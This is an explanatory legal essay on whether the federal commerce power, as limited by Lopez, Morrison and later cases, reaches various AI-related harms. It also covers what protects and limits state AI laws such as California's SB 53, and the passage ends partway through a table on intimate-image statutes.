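# State AI Law and the Limits of the Federal Commerce Power after Lopez and Morrison

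## The question and the constitutional terms it uses

In the United States, the federal government and the states have both begun to deal with artificial intelligence (AI), and the states have done more so far. State legislatures have taken up how chatbots interact with children, how employers use AI systems and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report. Whether they may continue depends largely on the US Constitution, which divides the power to make law between the federal government and the states.

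Congress regulates most business activity under its power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has held that this power does not reach some local, noneconomic harms: guns near schools in United States v. Lopez (1995) and violence against women in United States v. Morrison (2000). Some AI harms look similar. If a man uses a chatbot to write threats to his neighbor, the threat is local and is not a sale of anything. But a company sells the chatbot nationwide, so it is not obvious whether the commerce power reaches the threat. This raises two questions: what a state gains if some AI harms are beyond the commerce power, and what protects and limits state AI law for harms that Congress could also regulate.

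As of early December 2026, no federal statute generally overrides state AI law. President Trump's administration opposes much of that law and has tried to override it over the past year mainly through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

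### Federal power, state power and the rules for conflicts

Congress has only the powers that the Constitution gives it, such as the powers to tax, coin money and declare war. Lawyers call these enumerated powers because the Constitution lists them. A federal statute that rests on none of them is invalid, even if it is sensible policy. Chief Justice John Roberts restated the principle in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), a challenge to the 2010 health insurance reform, writing that the national government "possesses only limited powers; the States and the people retain the ..."

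The Commerce Clause, in Article I, is the entry on that list that matters most for AI. It lets Congress "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations, and among the several States." Lawyers call this the commerce power, and Justia's online commentary *Power to Regulate Commerce* calls it the direct source of the most important powers that the federal government uses in peacetime. Justia's *The Commerce Power of Congress Legally Granted by the Constitution* reports that the Court in *Lopez* described the power as covering the channels of commerce, the instrumentalities of commerce (trucks and aircraft, for example) and activities that substantially affect interstate commerce. Most disputes about local conduct concern the third category.

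Congress may have other ways to influence conduct that it cannot regulate under the commerce power, as the health insurance case shows. Congress had required most Americans to carry insurance or make a payment to the government. Roberts concluded that the commerce power did not allow Congress to order people into a market they had stayed out of, but the Court upheld the payment as a tax, since Congress may tax people who go without insurance. The case also limited Congress's use of federal funding to influence the states. John Dinan, introducing the opinion in Teaching American History's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, explains that Congress had threatened to withhold all federal Medicaid funding from states that did not expand the program, which pays for medical care for the poor. That funding was over 10 percent of most states' budgets, and the Court found the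 threat coercive. It had earlier allowed a threat to withhold 5 percent of a state's highway money, which was less than half of one percent of the state's budget.

A state legislature, unlike Congress, does not need a specific grant of power in the Constitution to pass a law. When the Constitution was written, state constitutions already recognized a general legislative power in the state governments, as the Heritage Foundation's *Reserved Powers of the States* notes. Courts call a state's general authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of its people the police power. The term covers much more than policing. Roberts's examples, in a passage of the 2012 opinion that Miller Politics reprints, were punishing street crime, running public schools and zoning land for development. The Tenth Amendment confirms that powers the Constitution neither delegates to the United States nor prohibits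 to the states "are reserved to the States respectively, or to the people." The Constitution Annotated (2022), the official commentary, treats this as a "truism". The amendment confirms powers the states never gave up and grants them no new ones. The police power does have limits. A state law that violates free speech or another constitutional right is void even if its subject is entirely local.

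Under the Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, and lawyers call the displacement of the state law preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress, distinguishes two forms. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, and implied when courts infer the intent to displace it from the federal law's structure and purpose. Both forms require a federal law. On the many subjects where both the federal and state governments may legislate, Congress must actually exercise its power if it wants to restrict the states, according to LegiSource's *Federal Law as Law of the Land*. A federal agency can also preempt state law, but only within the authority that Congress has delegated to it. The president's executive order of December 2025 was not such a federal law,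 and by itself it preempted no state AI law, according to JD Supra's *Trump Executive Order targets “Excessive” state AI laws*.

Courts have also inferred from the Commerce Clause a limit on the states that applies even when Congress has not acted, known as the dormant Commerce Clause. The clause's text only grants a power to Congress, but according to *The Political Economy of the Dormant Commerce Clause*, the Supreme Court has always behaved as though there were two commerce clauses, an active one for Congress and a dormant one for the states. The doctrine now bars state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it. A state that let only local companies sell AI tutoring software to its schoolchildren would almost certainly violate it.

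The dormant Commerce Clause could have become much broader. In Gibbons v. Ogden (1824), the lawyer Daniel Webster argued that the clause was meant to rescue commerce from the "legislation of so many different States" and put it under one uniform law. Taken to its end, that argument would have barred the states from regulating commerce at all, and it did not prevail in that form. According to Justia's *The Commerce Clause as a Restraint on State Powers*, it was "by no means conceded" that the clause alone took all such power from the states. That would have been a strange reading, given how much the states had regulated commerce before 1787. The Court settled on a middle course in Cooley v. Board of Wardens (1852), reproduced in Oregon State University's *The Commerce Clause*. Pennsylvania charged ships half the usual pilot's fee if they declined a local pilot. The Court upheld the charge,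 although it plainly fell on interstate and foreign trade, reasoning that some subjects need a single national rule while others, including harbor pilots, can have different rules in different places. Much of the argument about state AI law today is similarly about whether AI needs a single national rule.

### Three kinds of state AI law

State laws that affect AI differ in whom they bind and when. A developer duty binds the company that trains or supplies a model. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers of the largest models to assess and manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and to report serious incidents. The duty applies before anyone is harmed, and it covers work that the developer may do entirely in another state.

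A deployer duty binds whoever puts an AI system to use. For example, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act requires employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using software to analyze their recorded interviews. Such duties regulate decisions about a particular person, usually someone who lives in the state or is applying for a job there.

Liability after harm differs from both because it needs no AI statute. If a driver-assistance system steers a car into a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the manufacturer under ordinary state product liability law, much of which judges developed case by case long before anyone sold AI. State consumer protection law applies in the same way to a company that deceives customers with a chatbot. Troutman Pepper Locke's *State Enforcement in the Wake of Trump Executive Order* calls such rules "AI agnostic" and warns that developers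 and deployers ignore them "at their own peril".

The categories overlap in practice. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which the state has since replaced, put duties on both developers and deployers. A bank that trains its own lending model is a developer and a deployer. The prospect of a lawsuit may change how a company builds its product as much as a regulation would.

The distinction still matters because arguments against state AI law do not apply equally to all three. In *Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2026), a commentary from the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, Kevin Frazier and Antoine Langrée judge that Illinois's rules on AI in hiring are probably well within the police power. They consider California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act much more open to challenge because those laws regulate laboratories before any product is in use in the state.

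Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drawn nearly the same line in their FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from putting new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The bill would preserve generally applicable law and rules for deployers and users, as Broadband Breakfast reports. If it passed, the cyclist's lawsuit and the Illinois interview law would probably survive, while California would have to defend much of SB 53.

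### Four situations

A state AI law can stand in several positions relative to federal power, and the legal question is different in each:

- Congress could regulate the matter and has not. The state may regulate it, subject to the dormant Commerce Clause and to constitutional rights. Most state AI law is in this position, SB 53 included.
- Congress could regulate the matter and has overridden the states. State law gives way as far as the federal law displaces it, and the dispute is about how far that is. No general AI statute has done this, but narrower statutes have done it for particular products. Federal law on medical devices, for example, bars some state requirements that differ from the federal ones, and those devices increasingly contain AI.
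- The commerce power does not reach the matter. Congress cannot use that power to regulate the harm, though another power, such as taxation, might still be available. The state may regulate it under its police power, as before. The neighbor's threats might be an example, if a court treated them as a local crime and not as a use of a commercial service.
- The state's rule has its main effects in other states. Suppose a small state required every chatbot available to its residents to be trained without certain kinds of data. A developer that makes one model for the whole country might have to change it for everybody, and most of the people affected would have had no vote in the state that made the rule.

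One law can be in more than one of these positions. The training rule in the last example would also concern a matter that Congress has left alone, and critics of state developer duties center their case on that combination. A law's position can also change without an amendment to the law itself. If a statute like the FRONTIER Act took effect, SB 53 would move from congressional inaction toward preemption.

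### State power does not begin where federal power ends

States can regulate many subjects that Congress can also regulate. Frazier and Langrée report, and criticize as imprecise, the common answer that states may regulate whatever the federal government cannot. It is easy to go from there to thinking that states can regulate nothing else, which would invalidate most of the state law that Americans live under.

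Hiring law shows that state and federal authority can overlap. Congress forbids racial discrimination by private employers in the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which rests on the commerce power. Illinois forbids much of the same conduct in its Human Rights Act, and an employer in Chicago has to obey both. If state authority began only where federal authority ended, the Illinois statute would have been invalid from the start, and so would its recent amendment on AI in employment, which Frazier and Langrée themselves consider safe.

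The error comes from reading the Tenth Amendment as if it gave each government a separate area of authority. The amendment reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not delegate, but delegating a power to the federal government does not necessarily take it away from the states. The states lack some delegated powers because the Constitution expressly prohibits them, such as coining money and making treaties. It contains no such general prohibition on state regulation of commerce. States tax incomes that Congress also taxes, and they regulate food, wages, banks and pollution alongside federal law. Preemption doctrine exists because the two powers overlap over most of economic life, so valid state and federal laws can apply to the same subject.

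A state's authority to regulate AI does not depend on the harm being purely local, but people on both sides of the AI debate argue as though it did. A supporter of state law may feel obliged to prove that some AI harm is purely local, and an opponent may reason that AI is a national industry and so belongs to Congress. Frazier and Langrée come close to the opponent's mistake when they write that laws on the training of models are open to challenge because they "would invariably regulate interstate commerce". Nearly every state rule about a product regulates interstate commerce in that sense, including the rules on defective cars, and that alone does not make a state law invalid. Their better point is that the benefit of such laws to the state's own residents is "diffuse at best", which bears on whether the burden on other states is excessive.

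*Federalism & Algorithms* (2025), by the legal scholar Rubenstein, gives the sounder starting point. He argues that most AI regulation will fall comfortably within the states' authority over health, safety and well-being, and adds, "While federal law can preempt state law, the absence of federal law cannot." The dormant Commerce Clause qualifies this, as he recognizes, because it can defeat a state law even without a federal statute. But it limits how a state may regulate commerce without removing the state's authority to do so.

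Lopez and Morrison bear on state AI law only indirectly, because both cases were about what Congress may do. If a court held that some AI harm lay beyond the commerce power, the states would keep the same police power over it, but Congress could no longer use the commerce power to regulate that harm or to stop the states from regulating it.

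## What Lopez and Morrison decided and how later cases limited them

Before *Lopez* in 1995, the Supreme Court had not struck down a significant federal law under the Commerce Clause for more than fifty years, according to Teaching American History's *US v. Lopez*. In that time, the Court had upheld federal rules on factory wages, loan sharks, hotels that refused Black guests and wheat a farmer grew for his own use. Lawyers had good reason to doubt that courts would enforce any limit on the commerce power. *Lopez* and *Morrison* established that the power has an enforceable limit, although later cases have kept that limit narrow.

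### Guns near schools

In 1992 Alfonso Lopez, a 12th-grade student in San Antonio, carried a concealed handgun into his high school. Texas charged him under its own law against guns at schools, then dropped the case when federal prosecutors charged him under the Gun-Free School Zones Act of 1990, which made it a federal crime to knowingly have a gun on school grounds or within 1,000 feet of them. Lopez argued that Congress had no power to pass the act. The trial judge disagreed and convicted him. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the federal appeals court reversed the conviction because Congress had offered too little evidence that guns near schools affected interstate commerce.

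The Supreme Court also ruled for Lopez, by 5 to 4, but on broader grounds. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, explained what falls into each of the three categories that Congress may regulate:

- The channels of interstate commerce, such as highways, air routes and navigable rivers. Congress may keep harmful traffic out of them, for example by banning the shipment of stolen goods across state lines.
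- The instrumentalities of interstate commerce, and the people and things moving in it. Congress may protect these even from a threat within one state, as when a thief steals from an interstate shipment.
- Activities that substantially affect interstate commerce. Coal mining takes place in one state, but Congress may regulate it because of its effect on the national market.

The gun law did not concern channels or instrumentalities, so it had to pass the substantial effects test. Rehnquist concluded that it failed because having a gun near a school has nothing to do with "'commerce' or any sort of economic enterprise." The ban was also not an essential part of a larger regulation of a market, and the act lacked a jurisdictional element, which would have required prosecutors to prove in each case that the gun had a link to interstate commerce.

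The government argued that the link existed anyway. It said that violent crime is expensive, that insurance spreads the cost across the country, and that people avoid traveling to places they think are dangerous. It also said that guns disrupt schooling, which makes students less productive workers later. The majority's main objection was that this reasoning would let Congress regulate all violent crime, and also marriage, divorce, child custody and what schools teach, since all of these affect how productive people are. Rehnquist declined "to pile inference upon inference" in that way.

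Justices Anthony Kennedy and Sandra Day O'Connor joined the majority, but Kennedy also wrote a concurrence, which O'Connor joined, that put more weight on the states. He noted that more than 40 states already outlawed guns on or near school grounds and said a federal crime would keep states from trying other approaches. Justice Clarence Thomas wanted the Court to reconsider the substantial effects test. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for the four dissenters that Congress could reasonably conclude that gun violence damages education enough to harm the economy.

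Lopez changed less in practice than its reasoning might suggest. In 1996 Congress amended the Gun-Free School Zones Act to cover only a gun that "has moved in or that otherwise affects" interstate commerce. Most guns have crossed a state line, so the amended act covers nearly the same conduct as the original, and federal appeals courts have upheld it.

### Violence against women

The Violence Against Women Act of 1994 let the victim of a violent crime motivated by gender sue the attacker for damages, whether or not prosecutors had brought charges. Christy Brzonkala used it to sue two Virginia Tech football players, Antonio Morrison and James Crawford, who she said had raped her in 1994, when she was a freshman. *American Constitutionalism*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reports that a university disciplinary committee suspended Morrison for two semesters after finding that he had committed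 sexual assault, and cleared Crawford for lack of evidence. A senior official later set the punishment aside as excessive, and Brzonkala left the university. The federal courts never tried her allegations, because the defendants argued successfully that Congress had no power to create the right to sue.

The same five justices who had formed the majority in *Lopez* decided the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morrison* (2000). Rehnquist again wrote the opinion, and he drew four considerations from *Lopez*:

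- The economic character of the conduct. Wherever the Court had upheld federal regulation of local activity because of its combined effect on interstate commerce, the activity had been economic. Gender-motivated violence, he wrote, is "not, in any sense of the phrase, economic activity."
- A jurisdictional element. The right to sue had none. Another part of the same act did, because it made it a crime to cross a state line to commit domestic violence, and appeals courts had upheld that part.
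- Congressional findings. The gun law in *Lopez* had come with no findings about its effect on commerce, while Congress had gathered a great deal of evidence about violence against women.
- The length of the causal chain between the conduct and its effect on interstate commerce. The chain here was as long as in *Lopez*.

Morrison differed from Lopez mainly in its congressional findings. After four years of hearings, Congress found that fear of violence kept women from traveling between states and from taking jobs in interstate businesses, and that the violence itself lowered productivity and raised medical costs. A Senate report estimated that domestic violence cost between $5 billion and $10 billion a year.

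Rehnquist answered that courts ultimately decide whether an activity affects interstate commerce enough to come within the commerce power. Congress had also relied on the kind of reasoning the Court had rejected in *Lopez*, tracing each crime to its eventual effects on employment, production and spending. If that were enough, Congress could regulate any crime with large total effects nationwide. It could certainly regulate murder and assault in general, because gender-motivated violence is only part of violent crime and so must cost the economy less than the whole. The majority therefore did not need to doubt that the costs were real, and better evidence of them would not have saved the statute.

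The majority left open whether Congress may ever add up the effects of noneconomic conduct, as the Center for Individual Rights' *Women lose right to sue attackers in federal court*, a news report from the day of the decision, points out. The majority said only that the Court had never yet allowed it. A future Congress could therefore argue for adding up these effects to support a statute about noneconomic local harm, but it would have no Supreme Court precedent squarely on its side.

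*Morrison* also contains the Court's strongest language about the states. Rehnquist wrote that the punishment of local violence that is not directed at the channels, instrumentalities or goods of interstate commerce "has always been the province of the States." He could think of no better example of the police power than "the suppression of violent crime and vindication of its victims." Congress can punish violence that is directed at interstate commerce, such as an attack on a train or the hijacking of a truck, however local it is, and the majority did not question that.

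Brzonkala and the federal government, which had joined the case to defend the act, also relied on the Fourteenth Amendment. It forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws and gives Congress power to enforce that ban. Congress had evidence that police, prosecutors and judges in many states treated violence against women less seriously than other violence. The majority accepted that such bias could violate the amendment, but it rejected the argument because the amendment limits states, not private people, and the act let victims sue their attackers without doing anything to the officials responsible for the bias. The Court had applied the same limit in the 1880s, when it struck down federal laws against private racial violence and discrimination. The majority also objected that the remedy applied in every state, although Congress had found the bias only in some.

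The four dissenters argued that the distinction between economic and noneconomic activity would not work. Justice David Souter pointed out that before 1937 the Court had tried to limit Congress with similar distinctions, between commerce and manufacturing and between direct and indirect effects, and had abandoned them as unworkable. He also thought the evidence for the act was far more extensive than the evidence the Court had accepted when it upheld the ban on segregated hotels and restaurants in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Breyer asked whether a mugger who robs for money engages in economic activity. He also asked why it should matter whether chemical emissions come from factories or home fireplaces if they do the same commercial damage.

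Souter added that the states had not wanted this protection. Thirty-six of them had filed a brief defending the federal remedy, and only one had sided with the defendants. The majority answered both dissenters that the commerce power needs some limit, or it would become a general police power. That seems right as a reading of a Constitution that lists Congress's powers, but it does not settle Breyer's hard cases. A court still has to decide whether to describe a mugging as violence or as theft, and the outcome may depend on that choice.

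### Home-grown wheat and marijuana

The majorities in *Lopez* and *Morrison* left in place the cases that extended the commerce power furthest, explaining them as cases about economic activity. One of these was *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), which the Court in *Lopez* described as perhaps the most far-reaching.

Congress wanted to raise wheat prices during a long agricultural depression, so the government gave each farmer a quota. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, was allowed to plant 11.1 acres but planted 23. The government fined him 49 cents for each of 239 excess bushels, about $117 in all. Filburn argued that the excess had nothing to do with interstate commerce because he used wheat on his own farm to feed animals, make flour and sow the next crop. The Court unanimously ruled against him. It reasoned that a farmer who grows his own wheat does not buy any, and may decide to sell it if prices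 rise. Filburn's share was trivial, but his wheat "taken together with that of many others similarly situated, is far from trivial."

Under this approach, called aggregation, courts ask what would happen if everyone in the same position did the same thing. Almost any act that involves a marketable good will pass that test. If everyone baked bread at home, for example, bread sales would fall.

*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) tested whether *Lopez* and *Morrison* had changed this. California allowed patients to grow and use marijuana on a doctor's recommendation, while the federal Controlled Substances Act banned it. Federal agents destroyed six plants belonging to Diane Monson, who had severe back pain. Angel Raich, whose doctor believed that going without marijuana might kill her, got her marijuana free from two caregivers. Neither woman had crossed a state line or bought anything. The federal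 appeals court in California ruled for them, relying heavily on *Lopez* and *Morrison*.

The Supreme Court reversed by 6 to 3. Justice John Paul Stevens's majority opinion, reproduced in Justia's *Gonzales v. Raich*, gave several reasons, and each of them narrowed the two earlier cases:

- Courts do not decide whether local conduct, taken together, really does substantially affect interstate commerce. They ask only whether Congress had a "rational basis" for thinking so. It did, because home-grown marijuana is hard to tell from any other and some of it might reach the illegal market.
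- Lopez and Morrison had attacked a whole provision as beyond the commerce power. Raich and Monson conceded that the drug law was valid and asked for an exception for people like themselves. If Congress may regulate a class of activities, courts may not remove individual cases from it because they are trivial.
- The drug law regulated economic activity, which Stevens defined as "the production, distribution, and consumption of commodities." Growing a plant for one's own use is production, so by this definition it is economic even if nobody is paid.

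Justice Antonin Scalia had voted with the majority in both *Lopez* and *Morrison*, but he voted against the patients here. He reasoned that Congress may regulate even noneconomic local activity when doing so is a necessary part of a more general regulation of interstate commerce. For him, the question was whether the federal ban on the marijuana trade would work without covering marijuana grown at home, not whether growing it was economic.

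O'Connor objected in dissent that the decision rewarded Congress for writing broad statutes. If the majority was right, she wrote, *Lopez* was "nothing more than a drafting guide", because Congress could have reached guns in schools by banning the transfer or possession of guns everywhere, a ban that would have included enough commerce. Her criticism is hard to answer for guns, which people buy and sell in a large national market. It has less force for assault, because no one trades in assault and Congress could not easily present a ban on it as a necessary part of regulating a market. That makes *Morrison* the more secure precedent.

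### An insurance mandate and a drug robbery

*National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the health insurance case, added a different kind of limit. The government defended the insurance requirement with the logic of *Wickard*. It argued that uninsured people still fall ill, hospitals treat them, and the unpaid bills raise everyone else's premiums. Across the country, decisions not to buy insurance would therefore have an enormous combined effect on an interstate market.

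Chief Justice Roberts accepted that the effect was large but held that the power to regulate commerce requires existing commerce to regulate. Filburn was growing wheat when the government fined him, while people without insurance were doing nothing in the insurance market. If failing to buy a product were enough, he argued, Congress could order people to buy vegetables, since a poor diet also raises the cost of health care. He wrote that the clause is not a "general license to regulate an individual from cradle to grave," in a passage reprinted in an appendix to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026).

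The four justices who would have struck down the whole health law agreed with Roberts on this point in a separate opinion, so five justices rejected the commerce argument. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the other four, replied that the uninsured were already active in the relevant market, because more than 60 percent of them visited a doctor or an emergency room each year. The two sides again disagreed about how to describe the conduct, since Roberts looked at the market for insurance and Ginsburg at the market for health care. The rule against compelling commerce rarely applies, because most federal regulation governs how people do things they have already chosen to do.

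*Taylor v. United States* (2016) involved violence, as *Morrison* had, but the federal government won. David Taylor belonged to a Virginia gang that robbed suspected marijuana dealers. In one home the robbers took only jewelry, $40, two phones and a marijuana cigarette. Prosecutors charged him under the Hobbs Act, which prohibits robbery that affects commerce over which the United States has jurisdiction. Taylor wanted to show that his victims sold only marijuana grown in Virginia.

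The Court held 7 to 1 that this would not have helped him. Under *Raich*, Congress may regulate the whole marijuana market, including the part that never leaves a state. A robber who tries to take a dealer's drugs or drug money therefore affects commerce within federal jurisdiction, and prosecutors need not prove any further interstate effect. Justice Samuel Alito's opinion limited this holding to robberies that target drug dealers for their drugs or proceeds. Thomas, the only dissenter, would have required proof that the robbery itself affected interstate commerce.

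*Taylor* does not contradict *Morrison*, because the Hobbs Act has a jurisdictional element and the right to sue under the Violence Against Women Act had none. But it shows that such an element may be easy to satisfy. A home invasion is a local crime, yet this one became a federal crime because of what the robbers hoped to steal.

### Company ownership and home distilling

Two disputes in the federal appeals courts show how the limits work now. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 requires many companies to tell the Treasury Department who owns and controls them, to keep criminals from hiding money behind anonymous firms. According to Thomson Reuters' *11th Circuit Upholds Corporate Transparency Act*, a federal judge in Alabama held in 2024 that the law exceeded the commerce power because it regulated the "non-commercial act of incorporation," which he considered purely local.

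The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, unanimously reversed that ruling on December 16, 2025. Judge Andrew Brasher disagreed with the lower court about the law's subject, writing that it concerned owning and running companies, which are "commercial by their very nature." JURIST's *US appellate court finds corporate transparency law constitutional* also quotes the court as saying that the act works by "effectively prohibiting anonymous business dealings." Because the court treated the conduct as doing business anonymously, it could uphold the act based on the conduct's aggregate effect on interstate commerce.

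The case matters less in practice now because the Treasury has rewritten its rules. Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup* reports that early estimates had about 32 million companies making disclosures, while the Treasury now expects them from about 12,000 foreign companies. The business group that brought the case has asked the Supreme Court to review it, and the federal government filed its opposition on August 21, 2026, according to the U.S. Supreme Court docket, *No. 25-1201* (2026).

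Since the 1860s federal law has banned distilling spirits in a house or in a connected shed or yard, and offenders now face up to five years in prison. The Hobby Distillers Association, which had more than 1,300 members in 2023, sued with four people who wanted to make spirits at home. The government had sent one of them, Scott McNutt, a warning letter because it believed he might have bought a still.

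In July 2024 Judge Mark Pittman, a federal trial judge in Texas, held that neither the taxing power nor the commerce power supported the federal ban on home distilling. He assumed that home distilling, taken together, does affect the interstate market, but he thought Congress may reach local, noncommercial conduct only as part of a comprehensive scheme like the ones in *Wickard* and *Raich*. Federal alcohol law requires permits, regulates labels and forbids unfair competition, but it does not set how much whiskey a distillery may produce and is not designed to eliminate the market. Pittman compared the ban to the gun law in *Lopez*, since both punish possession of an object in a certain place and neither has a jurisdictional element.

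That reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Raich*. Whiskey is a commodity and distilling is production, so home distilling is economic activity by Stevens's definition, and the Court has relied on a larger regulatory scheme mainly to justify federal regulation of conduct that is not economic. Dorf on Law's *Growing Wheat or Weed is Economic Activity, and so is Making Booze* (2026) therefore treats the commerce power as the easiest way to defend the ban. Eli Nachmany saw the case as a chance to revive limits on Congress in matters that do involve commerce. His *Reviving the Commerce Clause, One Home-Distilled Spirit at a Time* predicted that an appellate ruling might be among the most consequential of the modern era.

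The government dropped its commerce argument on appeal, so the Fifth Circuit did not rule on it in *McNutt v. US Department of Justice*, decided on April 10, 2026. Judge Edith Jones noted that the government had forfeited the issue by not challenging Pittman's commerce analysis. Dorf on Law calls that concession "a blunder."

The government relied instead on its power to tax spirits and on the clause letting Congress pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its other powers. It argued that people can hide a still at home and so evade the tax. Jones answered that a ban on making spirits reduces tax revenue, and that the government's theory would let Congress ban almost anything done at home because it might conceal taxable activity. Eleven days later, in Ream v. United States Department of the Treasury, the Sixth Circuit upheld the same ban as a reasonable way to collect the tax,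 given distillers' history of evading it.

As of early December 2026, the Supreme Court is preparing to resolve that conflict. It agreed on October 19 to hear the government's appeal, and McNutt's side has until January 13, 2027 to file its main brief, according to the Court's docket in *Department of Justice v. McNutt* (2026). In its petition, the government asks only about the taxing power, and it has told the Court that it is "no longer advancing a commerce-power theory." The ruling will therefore probably leave *Raich* in place. It could still affect the commerce power, because Congress also needs the Necessary and Proper Clause to reach much local conduct under that power, and a stricter reading of the clause in a tax case might carry over to commerce cases.

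Baker & Hostetler's *Ream Cert Petition* (2026), filed in July for the distiller who lost in the Sixth Circuit, urges the Court to overrule or narrow *Raich*. The government has asked the Court to hold the petition until it decides McNutt's case, and objects that neither lower court in *Ream* considered the commerce power. If the Court overruled *Raich*, Congress might be unable to regulate production for one's own use merely by adding up its effects on interstate commerce, just as it cannot regulate local gun possession or assault that way.

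## Which AI harms lie outside the federal commerce power

Few AI harms clearly lie outside the commerce power. Whether Congress can address a harm usually depends on whether it regulates the harmful act or the AI tool involved. A federal law against assault would exceed the commerce power even if the attacker had planned the assault with a chatbot. A federal law on how companies build and sell chatbots, however, would very likely be valid, even if Congress passed it only to prevent assaults.

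Six cases help to show how far the power extends:

- A company sells a chatbot nationwide by subscription, and a customer comes to harm after following its advice.
- An employer screens job applicants with software that ranks women lower than equally qualified men.
- A man makes a sexual deepfake of a coworker, meaning a realistic fake image, and posts it online.
- He makes the same image on his home computer and never sends it to anyone. He uses an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can download it and run it offline.
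- A man plans an assault on his neighbor with a chatbot's help and carries it out.
- A hobbyist trains a small model at home for her own use.

In each case a court would ask whether a federal law fits one of the three categories from *Lopez* by regulating the channels of interstate commerce, its instrumentalities, or activities that substantially affect it. The four considerations from *Morrison* matter only if the law depends on the third category. Congress controls two of them, the jurisdictional element and the findings, when it drafts the statute. The cases therefore differ mainly in whether the conduct is economic and how directly it affects interstate commerce.

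### An assault planned with a chatbot

An assault on a neighbor is not economic activity, even if the attacker planned it with a chatbot. It affects the national economy only through medical bills, lost work and fear, and the Court in *Morrison* refused to uphold a federal law based on such indirect effects. A federal law against assaulting a neighbor would be equally invalid whether the attacker planned with a chatbot, with a friend or not at all. Congressional findings about the economic effects of AI-assisted violence would probably not save it, since extensive findings did not save the 1994 statute in *Morrison*.

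Congress could require a company that sells access to a chatbot to make the chatbot refuse to help plan an attack. Selling access is itself commerce, so a court would not need to trace the cost of assaults through the economy. Federal gun law has a similar division. The Court in *Lopez* struck down a ban on having a gun near a school, but federal law still requires gun dealers to be licensed.

Congress could also punish the attacker for how he used the chatbot. The Eleventh Circuit wrote in 2004 that Congress may prohibit harmful uses of the internet "regardless of whether those purposes would have a primarily intrastate impact" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Crime, the Commerce Clause, and the Internet*, 2025). Similarly, the federal murder-for-hire law already covers a killing arranged by telephone within a single state.

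A jurisdictional element can bring even the violence itself within federal reach. In United States v. Hill (2019), a man punched a coworker at an Amazon warehouse in Virginia because of the coworker's sexual orientation. The federal hate-crime law required proof of a link to commerce, and prosecutors relied on the victim's work packing goods for shipment. A jury convicted the man, but the trial judge set the verdict aside because he thought the commerce power did not reach the punch. The Fourth Circuit reinstated the verdict. It added, in a sentence the Congressional Research Service quotes, that it had found no case in which a federal criminal statute with such an element "has been held to exceed Congress's authority under the Commerce Clause."

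The commerce power therefore lets Congress regulate the chatbot service but not the assault itself. Congress's power to punish the attacker for using the tool is least certain. It should be able to do so if he typed his plans into an online service. If he ran an open-weight model on an offline laptop, he used no channel of interstate commerce while planning, and prosecutors would need some other link to it.

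### An injured customer and a rejected applicant

The nationwide chatbot fits all three *Lopez* categories. The company reaches its customers through the internet, its servers are instrumentalities of commerce, and selling subscriptions is an economic activity with large effects across state lines. Congress would not need a jurisdictional element or findings to regulate it. Offering the chatbot free would hardly matter, because companies that do so usually hope to earn money from advertising or paid upgrades.

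The argument for federal power is weakest when it moves from the product to the injury. Suppose a chatbot persuades a customer to stop taking his heart medicine, and he dies. A death is not commerce, and Congress could not use the commerce power to pass a general law on wrongful deaths. It could regulate how the company designs, tests and advertises the chatbot, and let injured customers sue over violations. Federal law already allows such suits when a company knowingly violates a consumer product safety rule.

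The hiring software is at least as easy a case for federal power. Hiring is economic activity, and Congress used the commerce power to ban discrimination in it in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Software that ranks applicants only changes how the employer discriminates. The act's ban on job discrimination applies to employers with at least 15 workers, but Congress chose that threshold and the Constitution probably does not require it. Parents who used an app to choose a babysitter would still be paying for work, and a court could consider the combined economic effect of all such hiring, as the Supreme Court did with Filburn's wheat.

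The argument is weaker where nobody is paid. A club that used the same software to choose its volunteers would not be hiring anyone, so Congress would need a different link to commerce to ban biased choices by clubs. It could still regulate the company that sold the club the software.

### A sexual deepfake posted online

In economic terms, posting a sexual deepfake of a coworker resembles the violence in *Morrison*. The poster sells nothing, and the harm is mainly to the victim's privacy, reputation and sense of safety. If Congress let victims sue over such images in a law that did not mention commerce, that law would have much the same defect as the one the Court struck down in 2000.

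Federal courts treat the internet as both a channel and an instrumentality of interstate commerce, according to the Congressional Research Service, so a federal law about using it can rest on those two categories. The judge then does not have to decide whether the conduct is economic or how remote its effect on interstate commerce is. In *U.S. v. Trotter* (2007), the Eighth Circuit applied this reasoning to the computers of a charity, the Salvation Army, because their internet connection made them part of a system "inexorably intertwined with interstate commerce."

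Congress has relied on this link in its recent work on intimate images. The comparison with the 1994 right to sue shows what it changed:

| Law or bill | Conduct covered | Required link to interstate commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Right to sue in the Violence Against Women Act of 1994, struck down in 2000 | Violent crime motivated by gender | None |
| Civil action of 2022 | Disclosing an intimate image without consent | Disclosure "in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce" or "using any means or facility" of it |
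| TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 | Publishing real or fake intimate images without consent, and threatening to do so | For publication, using "an interactive computer service" in "interstate or foreign commerce" |
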